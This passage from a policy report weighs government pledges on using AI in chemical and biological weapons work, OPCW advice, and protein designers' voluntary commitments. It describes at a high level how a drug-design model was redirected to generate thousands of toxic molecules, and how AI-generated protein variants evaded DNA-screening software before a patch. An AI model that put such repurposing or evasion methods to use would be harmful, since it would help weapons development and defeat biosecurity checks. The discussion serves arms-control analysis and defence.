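Read literally, pledge B might forbid this testing, because a government tester who asks a model for a weapon is using AI in something very like weapons research. The sensible way to read the pledge is by purpose, which allows the testing. Pledge C does conflict with it. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns help with new weapons, and the most direct test of that ability would be to have the model design one. Pledge C forbids a government to do this even for defence, so government testers would have to use harmless stand-ins for the real task and would be less sure of the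 result.

The table applies the two pledges to this work, and to the three projects on the assumption that an agency repeated them with AI.

| Work done with AI | Pledge B | Pledge C |
|---|---|---|
| Finding outbreaks, screening DNA orders | Allowed | Allowed, not listed |
| Designing vaccines and medicines | Allowed | Allowed; listed if the product is itself an agent |
| Forecasting a pathogen's evolution | Allowed | Unclear |
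| Asking a model about known weapons, as a test | Allowed if purpose decides | Allowed if purpose decides, not listed |
| Having a model design a worse agent, as a test | Disputed | Banned |
| Copying a strain that others have reported (Jefferson) | Allowed if defensive | Allowed if defensive, and listed |
| Building a replica bomb (Clear Vision) | Disputed | Disputed, not listed |
| Building a trial factory (Bacchus) | Disputed | Disputed, not listed |

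Pledge C's list would cover only Jefferson, although it was the easiest of the three projects to defend. The list includes the design of agents, toxins and chemicals, but not bombs or factories. Adding the treaty's phrase "weapons, equipment and means of delivery" would cover those too.

### How much a pledge should reassure anyone

Bayes' rule is a way to work out how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. The change depends on how much more often the evidence turns up when the belief is true than when it is false. The numbers in the following example are illustrative, not estimates of how real governments behave.

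Suppose 100 of 2,000 states (5%) have a hidden biological weapons programme. If 95% of the compliant states make a plain pledge, and 90% of the violators do too because they would lose little by lying, there will be 1,805 honest pledges and 90 false ones. An observer who hears a state make the pledge should put the chance that it has a hidden programme at 90 in 1,895, or about 4.7%, barely below the original 5%.

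Suppose the pledge requires states to disclose their defensive work. Of the compliant states, 60% would still sign, but only 10% of violators would, because the others fear exposure. The signatories would then be 1,140 compliant states and 10 violators, and the chance that a signatory is a violator would fall to about 0.9%.

Finally, suppose that 70% of compliant states use AI to design pathogens, all for defence, and that 90% of violators do too. If the observer learns that a state is doing this, the chance that it is a violator rises only to about 6.3%. So discovering even the most alarming-sounding activity would justify little extra suspicion if compliant states commonly do it too.

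| Evidence (all figures illustrative) | Share of compliant states | Share of violators | Starting from 5% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pledge | 95% | 90% | 4.7% | 48.6% |
| Pledge with disclosure | 60% | 10% | 0.9% | 14.3% |
| AI-aided pathogen design | 70% | 90% | 6.3% | 56.3% |

The last column is for a state that others already strongly suspect. Past cases give a rough guide to how often such suspicion is right. Nathan Paxton and Jaime Yassif's introduction to the essay collection *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* cites a count of 44 countries that have come under suspicion since 1915. Of these, 23 had or probably had a programme, three only considered one, and 18 probably never had one. Suspicion has often been wrong, but this does not mean that half of today's suspects are guilty, because the count covers more than a century and most of the 23 had given up their programmes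 by the time they joined the BWC.

In the example, 850 states refuse disclosure, and 90 of them are violators. A state that refuses therefore has about a 10.6% chance of being a violator, roughly twice the starting figure, though almost nine in ten of the states that refuse are innocent. A government that refused only to protect ordinary military secrets would still look somewhat guiltier.

The result for disclosure depends heavily on the assumption that only 10% of violators would accept it. If 40% thought they could get away with a false list, the chance would fall only to 3.4%. The Soviet Union filed false returns in the 1980s, so 40% may not be too high for disclosure that nobody checks. RAND (2026) argues that state programmes are hard to stop by restricting materials and are more likely to respond to higher costs or a higher risk of getting caught. For the same reason, a disclosure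 rule needs some way to detect false lists.

### Remedies and what they cost

A government could start by giving notice of sensitive defensive projects before they begin. Tucker wanted the United States to list all its biodefence work, including classified projects, in its BWC returns without the technical details. In 2002, a group of non-governmental organisations made a similar proposal to BWC members in a draft code, which Rosenberg reproduces. The code allowed results to stay confidential, but not the types or locations of the work.

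The Pentagon had come close to giving such notice in 1989, when it published a list of the facilities, contractors and projects in its biodefence programme. It stated that the programme developed no weapons, "even defensive ones", and no new pathogens. Giving notice is easy for a state, apart from the complaints it will attract, but a state can leave anything it wants to hide off the list.

Outside review would make a list harder to fake. According to Tucker, in 2004 each US agency checked its own compliance with the treaty, and the new national advisory board on biosecurity had no authority over classified work. He proposed a board drawn from several departments, with access to the most secret programmes. He acknowledged that such a board would have limits, noting that government lawyers had recently found arguments for ignoring the ban on torture.

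AI companies have tried a form of outside review that governments could copy. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, read the full chemical and biological section of a risk report that Anthropic had published only in redacted form, and then published its own conclusions. SecureBio described this review as the first of its kind, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*. A ministry could show everything to a few outsiders and let them publish their conclusions, though a foreign government would still wonder who had chosen them.

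Peer visits would answer that doubt, because foreign visitors would see the sites for themselves. France tried such an exercise in 2013, and Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg followed in 2015. *Strengthening Trust in Bioscience Research & Development*, by the Washington non-profit NTI, recommends a standard process for members to assess one another's compliance and a pilot project in which site visitors also collect samples and data. NTI presents these as steps between today's returns and full verification. It also suggests using AI to search public information for signs of weapons work, an idea included in the later US plan for monitoring the BWC.

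For AI design work, the data would be more useful than the samples, because a design leaves no physical material to sample. Visitors would need records of the models' runs and outputs. A host would be reluctant to hand these over, and could edit them first.

The strictest remedy is a ban on making newly designed agents, even for defence. Tucker proposed that the president renounce developing more harmful microbes for threat assessment and urge other countries to do the same. He would have allowed tests against agents that another country had already made, if the president approved each test. The 2002 draft code went further and rejected building any novel agent for threat assessment, even one with a single changed gene.

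Both proposals are based on the assumption that such work does little for defence. Scientists who guess at an enemy's next weapon tend to imagine what they would build themselves, and there are too many possibilities to prepare for each one. Enemark warns that a country doing this would be in an arms race with itself. It would also create things that could leak or that an insider could steal.

AI complicates this argument because a design tool can examine far more possibilities than a team of scientists could. Defenders might use one to look for weaknesses common to many possible threats and develop broad treatments against them, without making any of the threats. That weakens the case for building designed agents but strengthens the case for designing them on a computer, which pledge C forbids. A ban on building them might therefore be a better limit than pledge C's. It would restrict defenders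 less, and a breach would at least involve a laboratory that somebody could visit. The drawback is that the state would keep a collection of harmful designs, which a thief could copy more easily than they could steal a vial.

### Would disclosure help an attacker?

Officials under both Clinton and Bush opposed the BWC's draft inspection agreement, which the Bush administration rejected in the summer of 2001. They argued that it would show adversaries where America was most vulnerable. A state that announced it was testing a vaccine against a particular strain, for example, might reveal that it feared the vaccine would fail. Clarke defended the secrecy on the same grounds, saying of hostile countries, "The less information we give them about it, the better."

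Reporters then asked her whether the article had done any harm, and she said she did not think the level of detail revealed had harmed the programme. The Times had printed roughly what a public list would contain (which agency was doing what, and why), so her answer suggests that the United States could have declared the projects from the start and lost little.

The objection is stronger for results. If a model found a gap in a vaccine's protection, or a tester found a way past a model's safeguards, publishing the finding would help attackers until someone fixed the problem. Sometimes even a project's existence is sensitive. A foreign buyer might have learned from a notice about Clear Vision that the CIA knew the buyer was trying to get Soviet bombs. In such cases, a government could do as Tucker suggested and keep the sensitive part secret while explaining publicly why. Pledge C has no provision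 for this, and without one an intelligence service would probably advise its government not to sign.

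## The toxic-molecule demonstration and the OPCW's advice on AI

The American biodefence projects disclosed in 2001 left physical evidence, such as a replica bomb and a small factory. Two decades later, a drug company also investigated what an attacker could do, but it did not make anything.

In 2020 the organisers of Spiez CONVERGENCE, a conference in Switzerland, invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to speak about how someone might misuse AI software for drug discovery. The firm, based in Raleigh, North Carolina, looks for treatments for rare and infectious diseases. At the conference, scientists and companies meet arms control officials to consider how new research could affect the BWC and the CWC. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, has run the series with the university ETH Zurich since 2014. Brackmann,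 Gemünden and colleagues recall in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (2022) that the question "What harm could your research do?" made many participants rethink their work.

### The demonstration

Sean Ekins, the company's chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, took a program that normally helps the company avoid toxic molecules and had it look for them instead. In less than six hours it generated about 40,000 candidates. Some were known chemical warfare agents, but many were new, and the program rated a lot of the new ones as more toxic than a notorious nerve agent. In *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, a Scientific American article, Urbina said the exercise felt surreal because it was so similar to the company's ordinary work.

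The result made both men uncomfortable. They wondered whether they had crossed an ethical line just by running the program, and they decided not to narrow the list or test any of the molecules on it. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, thought they were right to stop once they had shown that the threat might be real.

They presented the work at the 2021 conference and published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022 as "Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery". Their co-authors were Filippa Lentzos of King's College London, who studies biological threats, and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory, who contributed in a personal capacity. The company also briefed the White House science office. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, used the case to argue for changes in US policy.

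A conference run by a government laboratory prompted a private company to produce the most famous example of AI designing chemical weapons. The purpose was to warn people, and no state programme was involved.

### What the result proved

A program of this kind proposes molecules and scores each one on how likely it is to have the effect the user wants. The scores are estimates based on data about other chemicals, and they tend to be less reliable for molecules that differ more from those already measured. Nobody made any of the new molecules, so nobody knows how many are poisonous.

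Sciencebase's blog post *Whoops! AI might have invented 40000 new toxic nerve agents…but probably not* raises the possibility that none of the molecules is toxic. At least some are, because the list included known warfare agents, but their presence doesn't show how many of the others were wrongly predicted to be toxic. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of computer methods in cancer drug design, states the finding more carefully: the company showed how easily someone can redirect a drug-design tool and how many candidates it then produces, which is worrying whether or not those candidates would work.

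Other critics thought that even working candidates would be far from a weapon. In Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions*, Chris Bassil pointed out that a new molecule must be stable and suitably volatile, and that someone must find the raw materials and make it. Such obstacles partly explain why AI alone has not produced miracle drugs, and he expected them to hold back new poisons too, at least in the near term. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies past weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that these programmes had repeatedly found that what seemed possible in theory might not work in practice. She thought new rules could be premature until someone showed that the technology readily helps people develop weapons.

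Other critics argue that new agents are unnecessary. Marc-Michael Blum, a former head of the OPCW's laboratory, argued in a reply titled "No chemical killer AI (yet)" that making the traditional agents, which chemists already know how to do, is easier than working out how to make a new one. Brackmann and colleagues, who helped organise the conference, repeat his argument with approval. *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022) calls the fear of AI inventing warfare agents an "unreasonable spectre", "as if we didn't already have enough of them".

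These objections apply more to some attackers than others. A small group would struggle with the manufacturing problems Bassil describes, while a government with trained chemists, factories and test ranges could solve at least some of them. Governments are also the most likely to want a new agent despite having access to old ones. An unfamiliar agent might be harder to detect or treat, and might not appear on the treaty's lists. The Soviet Union had such motives long before AI, when its chemists secretly developed a family of nerve agents that the CWC's lists later left out. AI could shorten that kind of search, although the Soviet chemists also had to make and test what they found.

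Ekins and his co-authors answered that they had wanted to draw attention to a risk. Ekins told Scientific American that he didn't want to portray the tools as bad, because they have a lot of value, but that there is a "dark side" to them. The title of a follow-up letter, *A teachable moment for dual-use* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022), suggests the same aim. This is a fair defence of publishing the result, but it doesn't answer Blum's point. A warning can be justified even if the danger is some way off, and it can also turn out to be wrong. Brackmann and colleagues mention that people at earlier conferences worried that 3D printing would help weapons makers get around export controls, and by 2022 the technology had not developed as they feared.

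"Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery" proposes measures for companies and scientists. Developers would check users' credentials before giving them access to sensitive models, and would limit what they can generate. Hendrix, writing for Tech Policy Press, also lists ethics training for science and computing students and a code of conduct for industry. A government that runs its own copy of a program would not have to pass anyone's credential check. Training would not do much either, because it is meant to make well-meaning scientists aware of a danger that people in a weapons programme already know about.

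### Why lists fall behind and the ban does not

The CWC's three schedules contain a few dozen entries in total. Some entries cover whole families of related chemicals, so a computer-generated molecule may already be on a list. But the schedules were never meant to include every poison. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a thousand of the company's 40,000 candidates would work as a weapon. Less than a day of computing would then have produced 40 new agents, nearly as many as there are entries in all three schedules.

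Governments change the schedules slowly. In March 2018 attackers used one of the Soviet-designed nerve agents in Salisbury, England. CWC members agreed by consensus in November 2019 to add that family to Schedule 1, and the change took effect in June 2020. It was the first addition since the treaty came into force. Members would find it much harder to agree on molecules that nobody had ever made, let alone used to poison anyone. They would also have to publish the new entries, and any reader could then learn which molecules experts considered promising as weapons.

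The general purpose criterion avoids this problem because it covers even chemicals that no one has thought of before. Brackmann and colleagues note that the company's candidates would still be chemical weapons if anyone used them as weapons.

The gap is therefore in detection. A state that secretly made an unlisted agent would break the treaty, but inspectors would have no routine reason to visit unless the plant came under the separate rules for other chemical factories. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the final report of a group of its scientific advisers, estimates that thousands of molecules related to known agents might be similarly lethal but fall outside current controls.

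A pledge should follow the criterion and not list chemicals. All three sample pledges do this by referring to weapons in general. Pledge C also forbids a state to design an agent "more dangerous than those already known", which the demonstration shows would be hard to apply. A program can wrongly rate a molecule as more toxic than any known agent, and a public laboratory looking for medicines will occasionally generate such a molecule and discard it. A drafter could avoid most of these problems by limiting pledge C to molecules that a state deliberately seeks for their toxicity.

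### How the OPCW took up the subject

The OPCW had begun to look at AI before the company gave diplomats a memorable example. The CWC provides for a Scientific Advisory Board, a standing group of experts who advise the Director-General on relevant science. Its members discussed AI at a workshop in Brazil in 2017 and covered it in part of a section of their report to the 2018 review conference. In June 2022, three months after the company's paper appeared, the board held a two-day workshop on AI in chemistry, which the OPCW describes as carrying out a recommendation from 2018. The advisers' final report devotes one paragraph to the demonstration.

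In April 2024 the OPCW's Director-General, Fernando Arias, invited ten outside experts to discuss AI. AiXist (2025), a consortium of non-governmental organisations concerned with AI and existential risk, lists IBM, Google DeepMind and Accenture among the participants. In June Arias spoke at a German government conference in Berlin on AI and weapons of mass destruction, and in July he announced a temporary working group on AI.

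In October, Morocco and the OPCW held a global conference on AI and the CWC in Rabat, with 190 participants from 46 member states. According to an OPCW staff note (OPCW, 2025), the conference stressed that every region should have access to the benefits of AI, and that AI could help developing countries carry out the treaty. These reasonable concerns are about sharing technology, not about governments limiting their own use of it.

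The OPCW also ran an AI Research Challenge and chose four projects to run through 2025. In one, Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory worked on tools that compare samples of chemical warfare agents by their chemical signatures. The laboratory is part of the Ministry of Defence, so this was a military institution using AI on chemical weapons for a non-offensive purpose. Any of the three sample pledges would allow this work because the tools recognise agents rather than design them.

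### What the working group found

The working group ran from January to December 2025. Its 15 members came from 14 countries and included academics and people from the chemical and technology industries. Catharina Müller-Buschbaum, a member of the Scientific Advisory Board, chaired it, and Hajar Mousannif was vice-chair. The European Union and the United States paid for its work, and China hosted its second meeting in Shanghai. The United States and China therefore both supported technical advice on AI and chemical weapons, though neither mentioned such weapons in its official accounts of their summits.

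At a seminar in Shanghai that same month, Arias listed misuse among the risks that AI poses to the treaty, "including by non-state actors", in the words of DGE Europe's *Shanghai convened experts on AI and chemical safety*. That wording could also cover misuse by states, but he did not single them out.

The central finding of the group's 120-page report, published in March 2026, is that AI is already changing the parts of chemistry that matter most to the treaty. Chemists now use it to propose molecules, predict their properties and plan how to make them. The last of these uses partly answers the critics who said in 2022 that the demonstration did not address synthesis. The advisers think that planning tools can reduce the time and expertise a chemist needs. They also point out that the need for practical experience, ingredients and equipment has always limited illicit work, and a plan does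 not supply the ingredients or equipment.

Automated laboratories could make it easier still to turn a design into a substance. In a cloud laboratory, a customer sends instructions over the internet and machines at the provider's site carry out the experiment. A self-driving laboratory also uses AI to choose each experiment from the results of the last. The working group found that such systems are still most common in advanced research but are becoming commercial products. It cites a RAND paper that identified 15 organisations running cloud laboratories.

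The OPCW's advisers worry that investigators who track purchases of chemicals and equipment may miss some of the activity when a customer never handles either. Governments have always been able to hide their purchases better than private buyers, so for state programmes the number of people involved may matter more for detection. The West learned about the Soviet biological programme largely from insiders who defected, and a programme that automated much of its laboratory work would have fewer insiders.

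On the other hand, automated laboratories can keep detailed digital records. The advisers say this could improve transparency, depending on how operators design and run the systems. The benefit might be significant for a state pledge, because a government could show the records to foreign visitors as evidence that it was keeping its word. However, it could edit them first, as it could with records from design models.

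### What the advisers recommended

The working group made 16 recommendations, nearly all of them tasks for the OPCW. The group advised the OPCW to keep following developments in AI and to hire staff who understand them. It also advised the OPCW to keep a list of companies that sell AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, paying special attention to tools that anyone can use without an identity check, and to tell those companies about the CWC.

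Some of the advice deals with basic record-keeping problems. About 90 governments send declarations, which range from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. Nearly a third of these governments use non-standard formats, including handwritten pages, and staff have to enter those declarations by hand, which takes time and introduces mistakes. The advisers want an AI system to digitise and translate the documents, with experts checking the results. It could then flag discrepancies, such as one country declaring an export that the buyer never declared as an import. This would improve checks on declared chemicals, but it would not find undeclared designs.

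The advisers also want a list of warning signs, such as unusual patterns of queries on a synthesis-planning service, that authorities in member states would use to recognise misuse of AI. This assumes that the government is policing misuse. If a defence ministry were running a weapons programme, its own national authority would be unlikely to report it, and a model running on the ministry's computers would send no queries to a commercial service.

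The 16 recommendations do not include a commitment by governments about their own use of AI. The closest is a scheme to pair member states that have advanced AI skills with those that have fewer, partly to promote "a shared understanding of responsible AI use". A separate training programme would offer guidance on using AI safely in chemical production and research. A state could take part in both without saying anything about its military laboratories.

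The advisers did not consider a pledge and reject it. *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* (Hotchkiss and Mousannif, 2026), a presentation of the findings, describes the analysis as "policy-neutral" and leaves political considerations to the Director-General and the member states. The group's report also acknowledges that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. Even so, the group was asked which existing safeguards could help prevent misuse, and its report describes the Bletchley Declaration and the summits on military AI. The group could have listed a commitment by governments as an option without endorsing it. It probably left this out because people at the OPCW usually think of AI misuse as something that outsiders do and governments prevent.

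### The advice that pledge C would forbid

One of the recommendations raises the problem of defensive research, because it would in effect have the OPCW repeat the company's demonstration regularly and with more care. The advisers suggest that the OPCW explore using AI to map the molecules related to known warfare agents and to search for ways of making those agents that current controls would miss. Inspectors could then learn what to look for before anyone used these molecules or methods.

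No state's pledge would bind the OPCW, but the OPCW relies on designated laboratories for difficult chemical analysis. These are national institutions that it has tested and approved, and several belong to governments or armed forces. The table shows how the sample pledges would treat work of this kind in a state laboratory.

| Work done with AI | Pledge A | Pledge B | Pledge C |
|---|---|---|---|
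| Recognising known agents in samples | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, not listed |
| Predicting whether an existing chemical is toxic | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, not listed |
| Repeating the 2022 demonstration as a warning | Allowed | Disputed | Banned |
| Mapping unlisted relatives of known agents for inspectors | Allowed | Allowed if purpose decides | Listed, and banned where it designs a worse agent |

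Pledge C has a serious fault. It would have stopped a government laboratory from carrying out the demonstration that did much to publicise the danger, and it would stop state laboratories from helping with some of the preparation that the OPCW's advisers want. A drafter could add an exception for work that the OPCW requests in writing, provided the laboratory gives it the full results in confidence. The exception would be narrow, and the OPCW, as a body outside the state, would know about each project.

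It would also create a risk of theft, because a collection of likely new agents, with notes on which ones current controls would miss, would be useful to any weapons programme. In April 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian military intelligence officers whom it accused of trying to break into the OPCW's wireless network. The OPCW keeps its most sensitive information on computers with no connection to outside networks, and it would need to protect such a collection at least as carefully. It might be safer to store only what a detector needs to recognise a molecule and to delete any instructions for making it.

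### Where a chemical weapons pledge could be made

CWC members meet every year as the Conference of the States Parties, which could adopt a joint statement on AI, as it did with the 2021 decision on incapacitating chemicals. That decision went to a vote, and relations among members have not improved since. China Daily's *China calls for multilateralism in ban on chemical weapons* (2025) reports that at the November 2025 session China complained of growing "politicization and division", which it said was challenging the tradition of deciding by consensus. A joint text that touched on military research would probably face the same difficulty in reaching consensus.

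A single government could make pledge B without consensus by reading it out in its national statement at the conference. Article IX of the CWC lets one member ask another to clarify anything that raises doubts about compliance, and the other has to answer within ten days. A government could already use this to ask about AI design work that looked like weapons development. If the state concerned had made pledge B, the questioner could also compare that state's answer with a specific public promise about research, and ask the responsible minister to explain any difference.

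## The scientists' commitments of 2024 on AI protein design

Scientists who build AI design tools have made promises about their own work, whereas the OPCW's advisers proposed no commitment by governments. More than 100 of these scientists signed *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI for Protein Design* (2024). Many medicines, industrial enzymes and natural toxins are proteins.

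The statement grew out of a summit in October 2023 at the Institute for Protein Design, part of the University of Washington's medical school. David Baker, the institute's director and an early signatory, later shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins by computer. Other early signatories included the Harvard geneticist George Church and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, according to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* (2024).

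Within a week, 154 scientists from 28 countries had signed (Rosetta Commons, *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools*, 2024), and by April 2025 there were 186 signatories. Researchers who develop AI tools for protein design can sign, and anyone else can join a separate list of supporters. Six of the 186 gave an address in China and three gave one in Israel, which belongs to neither the BWC nor the CWC. None gave an address in Russia. All signed as individuals, so their signatures do not mean that their institutions endorse the text.

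### What the signatories promised

The statement sets out five principles and ten voluntary commitments, with suggestions for carrying out each one. Signatories may choose whichever ways are "appropriate for them".

Neither the principles nor the commitments mention weapons or the BWC. They come closest in the first commitment, in which signatories promise to "refrain from research that is likely to cause overall harm or enable misuse". The word "overall" lets a scientist weigh harm against benefit, which Article I of the BWC does not allow for weapons. Someone at a defence laboratory could design a toxin and conclude that the overall effect was good because the design would help the country prepare for an attack.

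Under the second commitment, signatories support preparations for disease outbreaks, which can include research on dangerous pathogens. A signatory could therefore do biodefence work for a ministry without breaking the commitments. This is sensible, but it leaves outsiders with the same difficulty as pledge B.

The third and fourth commitments concern synthetic DNA. Signatories promise to buy it only from companies that screen orders for dangerous sequences, and to help improve the screening. They argue that "no computationally designed protein can cause real-world harm unless it is physically produced". They therefore put the main check at the stage when a design is physically made, while pledge B applies earlier, to research and design. The later check makes sense for private users, who usually have to order DNA, but it is much weaker for a state that can make its own.

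Signatories also promise to test their software before releasing it and to limit the release of anything with serious risks that they can't fix. But they favour openness by default, and a defence ministry can download whatever they publish. They warn against using exaggerated risks as an excuse to restrict science.

The eighth commitment is to report "concerning research practices", such as an intention to use protein design for harm. This idea goes back to the summit. The Institute for Protein Design's *Results from our summit on responsible AI* (2023) explained that commitments could encourage ethical behaviour by creating an obligation to report.

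The organisers do not intend to enforce the commitments, GeekWire (2024) reported. By contrast, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), an American research group, sets at least a mild penalty: scientists must follow the principles in its *Statement of Ethics in Engineering Biology Research* to remain in good standing. Losing colleagues' good opinion could hurt a university professor but would matter less to someone whose employer keeps the work secret. A commentary on the protein designers' statement, *Over 150 scientists commit to ensure AI safety in synthetic biology research*, called the commitments "long on general principles and relatively short on concrete actions". It also suggested that they might forestall burdensome regulation, which gives scientists a reason to sign that has little to do with weapons.

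### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

The promise to buy DNA only from companies that screen orders is the easiest of the ten to check. To make a designed protein, a laboratory usually orders DNA that encodes it. These companies compare the order with sequences from known dangerous organisms and toxins, and investigate the customer if they find a match.

The screening of DNA orders owes much to a 2006 Guardian investigation, in which a reporter had a piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a London flat. Three years later, five large suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common screening protocol. According to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), the consortium had grown to 23 members, which had to demonstrate on joining that they could screen orders but did not have to do so again.

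Baker and Church had gone further two months before the statement appeared, arguing in *Science* that manufacturers should screen and log every synthetic DNA sequence. Investigators could decrypt the records after a new biological threat emerged (Institute for Protein Design, *David Baker and George Church call for enhanced controls on DNA synthesis*, 2024). A log would help even when the screening software had missed the danger, and knowing that orders were recorded might deter some people from placing them.

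Governments have mostly used funding to encourage screening. Under the 2024 US framework, researchers who buy synthetic DNA with federal research funding must use suppliers that screen. Wheeler (2025) notes in *Responsible AI in biotechnology* that Britain has also issued its first guidance for suppliers. The US framework also calls for suppliers to check who their customers are. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) advises suppliers to assess customer identity for all orders and to verify that anyone ordering a sequence of concern has a legitimate reason.

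Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* notes that both Biden and Trump issued executive orders requiring recipients of federal funding to use DNA suppliers that screen orders. Trump's order, in May 2025, also told officials to revise or replace the 2024 framework. Because the funding requirement does not affect suppliers whose customers use only private money, an open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, asks Congress to make both practices mandatory by law. INHR wants governments to extend such rules to makers of desktop machines that let laboratories produce their own DNA.

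None of this would do much to stop a state programme. Identity checks are supposed to approve customers like a government biodefence institute. Such an institute could explain an order for toxin DNA truthfully, or at least plausibly, as work on a vaccine or a detector. If it made its own DNA, no supplier would see an order. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a large supplier, said that the company had referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. He took this as a sign that very few people attempt misuse. That may be true of private customers, but the low number of referrals is not evidence about governments, because their orders would look legitimate.

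### The test of the screening software

The screening also had a technical weakness. For *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues used open-source design software to generate more than 75,000 variants of dangerous proteins on a computer, changing the sequences in ways that might preserve the proteins' function. The screening tools that DNA suppliers use could not reliably detect these variants.

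The team, led by Horvitz at Microsoft, did not disclose the problem while it worked with others on a fix. Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* describes a ten-month effort, partly modelled on how cybersecurity teams handle emergencies, that ended with a patch for suppliers worldwide. The patch greatly improved detection, but the software still missed a small fraction of the variants.

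The researchers made none of the proteins, so the experiment shows that rewritten sequences could get past the software but not that the proteins would work. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, told reporters that laboratory work would be an important reality check, but tricky because treaties against biological weapons might prohibit it. Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention would probably allow a small test with a protective purpose, but after the argument over the American projects of 2001, a scientist could reasonably hesitate to run one.

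Another group avoided the problem by testing the idea with harmless proteins. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) write in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* that the group's results suggest design tools may not yet be good enough to produce proteins that both work and escape the patched software. In their own study, they gave four patched screening programs a harder test. Two did well without further changes, and the other two did better after upgrades. They concluded that patched software works against widely used design tools, but they expect it to become less effective as those tools improve. Software that predicts what a sequence does, instead of comparing it with known threats, is not ready for suppliers to use.

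Pledge A would allow a state laboratory to repeat the 2025 study, and so would pledge B if the purpose of the work decides what is banned. Pledge C would put the project on the yearly list because it involves designing toxins. Whether pledge C would also ban it depends on whether a toxin that is no more poisonous than the original but harder to screen for counts as "more dangerous".

Another fault in pledge C is that it makes no provision for keeping sensitive details secret. The way the team published its results could help with this. The researchers and *Science* withheld some data and software, and a non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, decides who has a legitimate need to see them. A government could similarly announce that a defensive project exists and leave the details with an outside body. But it would have to trust that body with its secrets,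 which an intelligence service might refuse to do.

### Whether signatories changed what they do

The 2025 study is the best evidence that people acted on the commitments. Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann had signed the statement, three of their co-authors were on the list of supporters, and the statement recommends exercises of this kind. But Microsoft and the screening firms had their own reasons to look for the weakness and might have done so without the commitments.

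Nobody appears to have published an audit of where the other signatories buy DNA or how they test their software. A change in buying habits would be hard to attribute to the statement, since Americans with federal grants had to use suppliers that screen anyway. In February 2025, almost a year after the statement, Wheeler wrote that nobody had publicly reported a direct test of how biological design tools could be misused. That seems inconsistent with the promise to evaluate software continuously, although some developers may have run tests and kept the results private to avoid helping an attacker.

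The public follow-up consisted mainly of discussion. Rosetta Commons (2025), a community of laboratories that develop protein software, drew on a roundtable, a workshop and a survey of members to answer a US government request for views on AI models for chemistry and biology. Rosetta Commons' *Biodesign in Focus* (2025) describes a January 2025 event at which scientists, funders and policymakers reaffirmed the commitments. A workshop held at about the same time produced recommended actions, published as *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*, which include work on screening that can handle AI designs. This work is useful, and scientists could hardly have improved the screening without talking to suppliers and officials, but it doesn't show that a typical signatory's laboratory does anything differently.

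### Asilomar and the Tianjin guidelines

Ian Haydon, who helped prepare the 2024 statement, told GeekWire that the "explicit model" for the summit was the Asilomar conference of 1975. About 140 people, most of them biologists, met in California that February to discuss recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They had already voluntarily paused some experiments, and they agreed that most could resume with precautions matched to the risk.

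In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines based on this work and made its grants depend on following them, so within about a year there was a penalty for breaking the scientists' rules. The US rule on buying DNA is also enforced through funding, as a pledge written into the contracts of state laboratories would be.

Asilomar is less encouraging as a precedent for weapons. Its organisers left biological warfare off the agenda and concentrated on accidents. Soviet scientists attended, less than two years after their government had founded Biopreparat as cover for its biological weapons programme. The scientists' agreement on laboratory safety did not stop that programme.

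The InterAcademy Partnership's *Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists*, completed in 2021, set out ten principles for biological research generally. Their opening text warns that people could misuse advances in biology to develop biological weapons, and it encourages governments as well as scientists and institutions to write elements of the guidelines into their own rules.

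Scholars at Tianjin University drafted a model code, which China and Pakistan submitted to the BWC review conference in 2016, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP endorses Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines*. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership then helped turn it into the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, in close contact with the American and Chinese foreign ministries. The US State Department supported the American side of the work, according to the Johns Hopkins center's *International Guidelines for Biosecurity Ethics*. As long as the rules were for scientists, the two governments could therefore cooperate on rules about biological weapons at a time when they agreed on little else.

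In September 2021 China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, formally introduced the guidelines to BWC members. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Pakistan Press BWC on New Guidelines*, he and his Pakistani colleagues wanted all members to endorse them at the next review conference. In a working paper for that conference, China and Pakistan (2022) said that they and their co-sponsors "fully subscribe" to the guidelines. The conference ended in December 2022 without endorsing them.

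The working paper shows that governments will publicly endorse a text that scientists helped write, but the two governments endorsed rules for other people's behavior. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' version encourages all stakeholders to adopt the guidelines voluntarily and adapt them to their own situation. INHR recommends the Tianjin text as a precedent for AI, again mainly for codes that would apply to companies and researchers.

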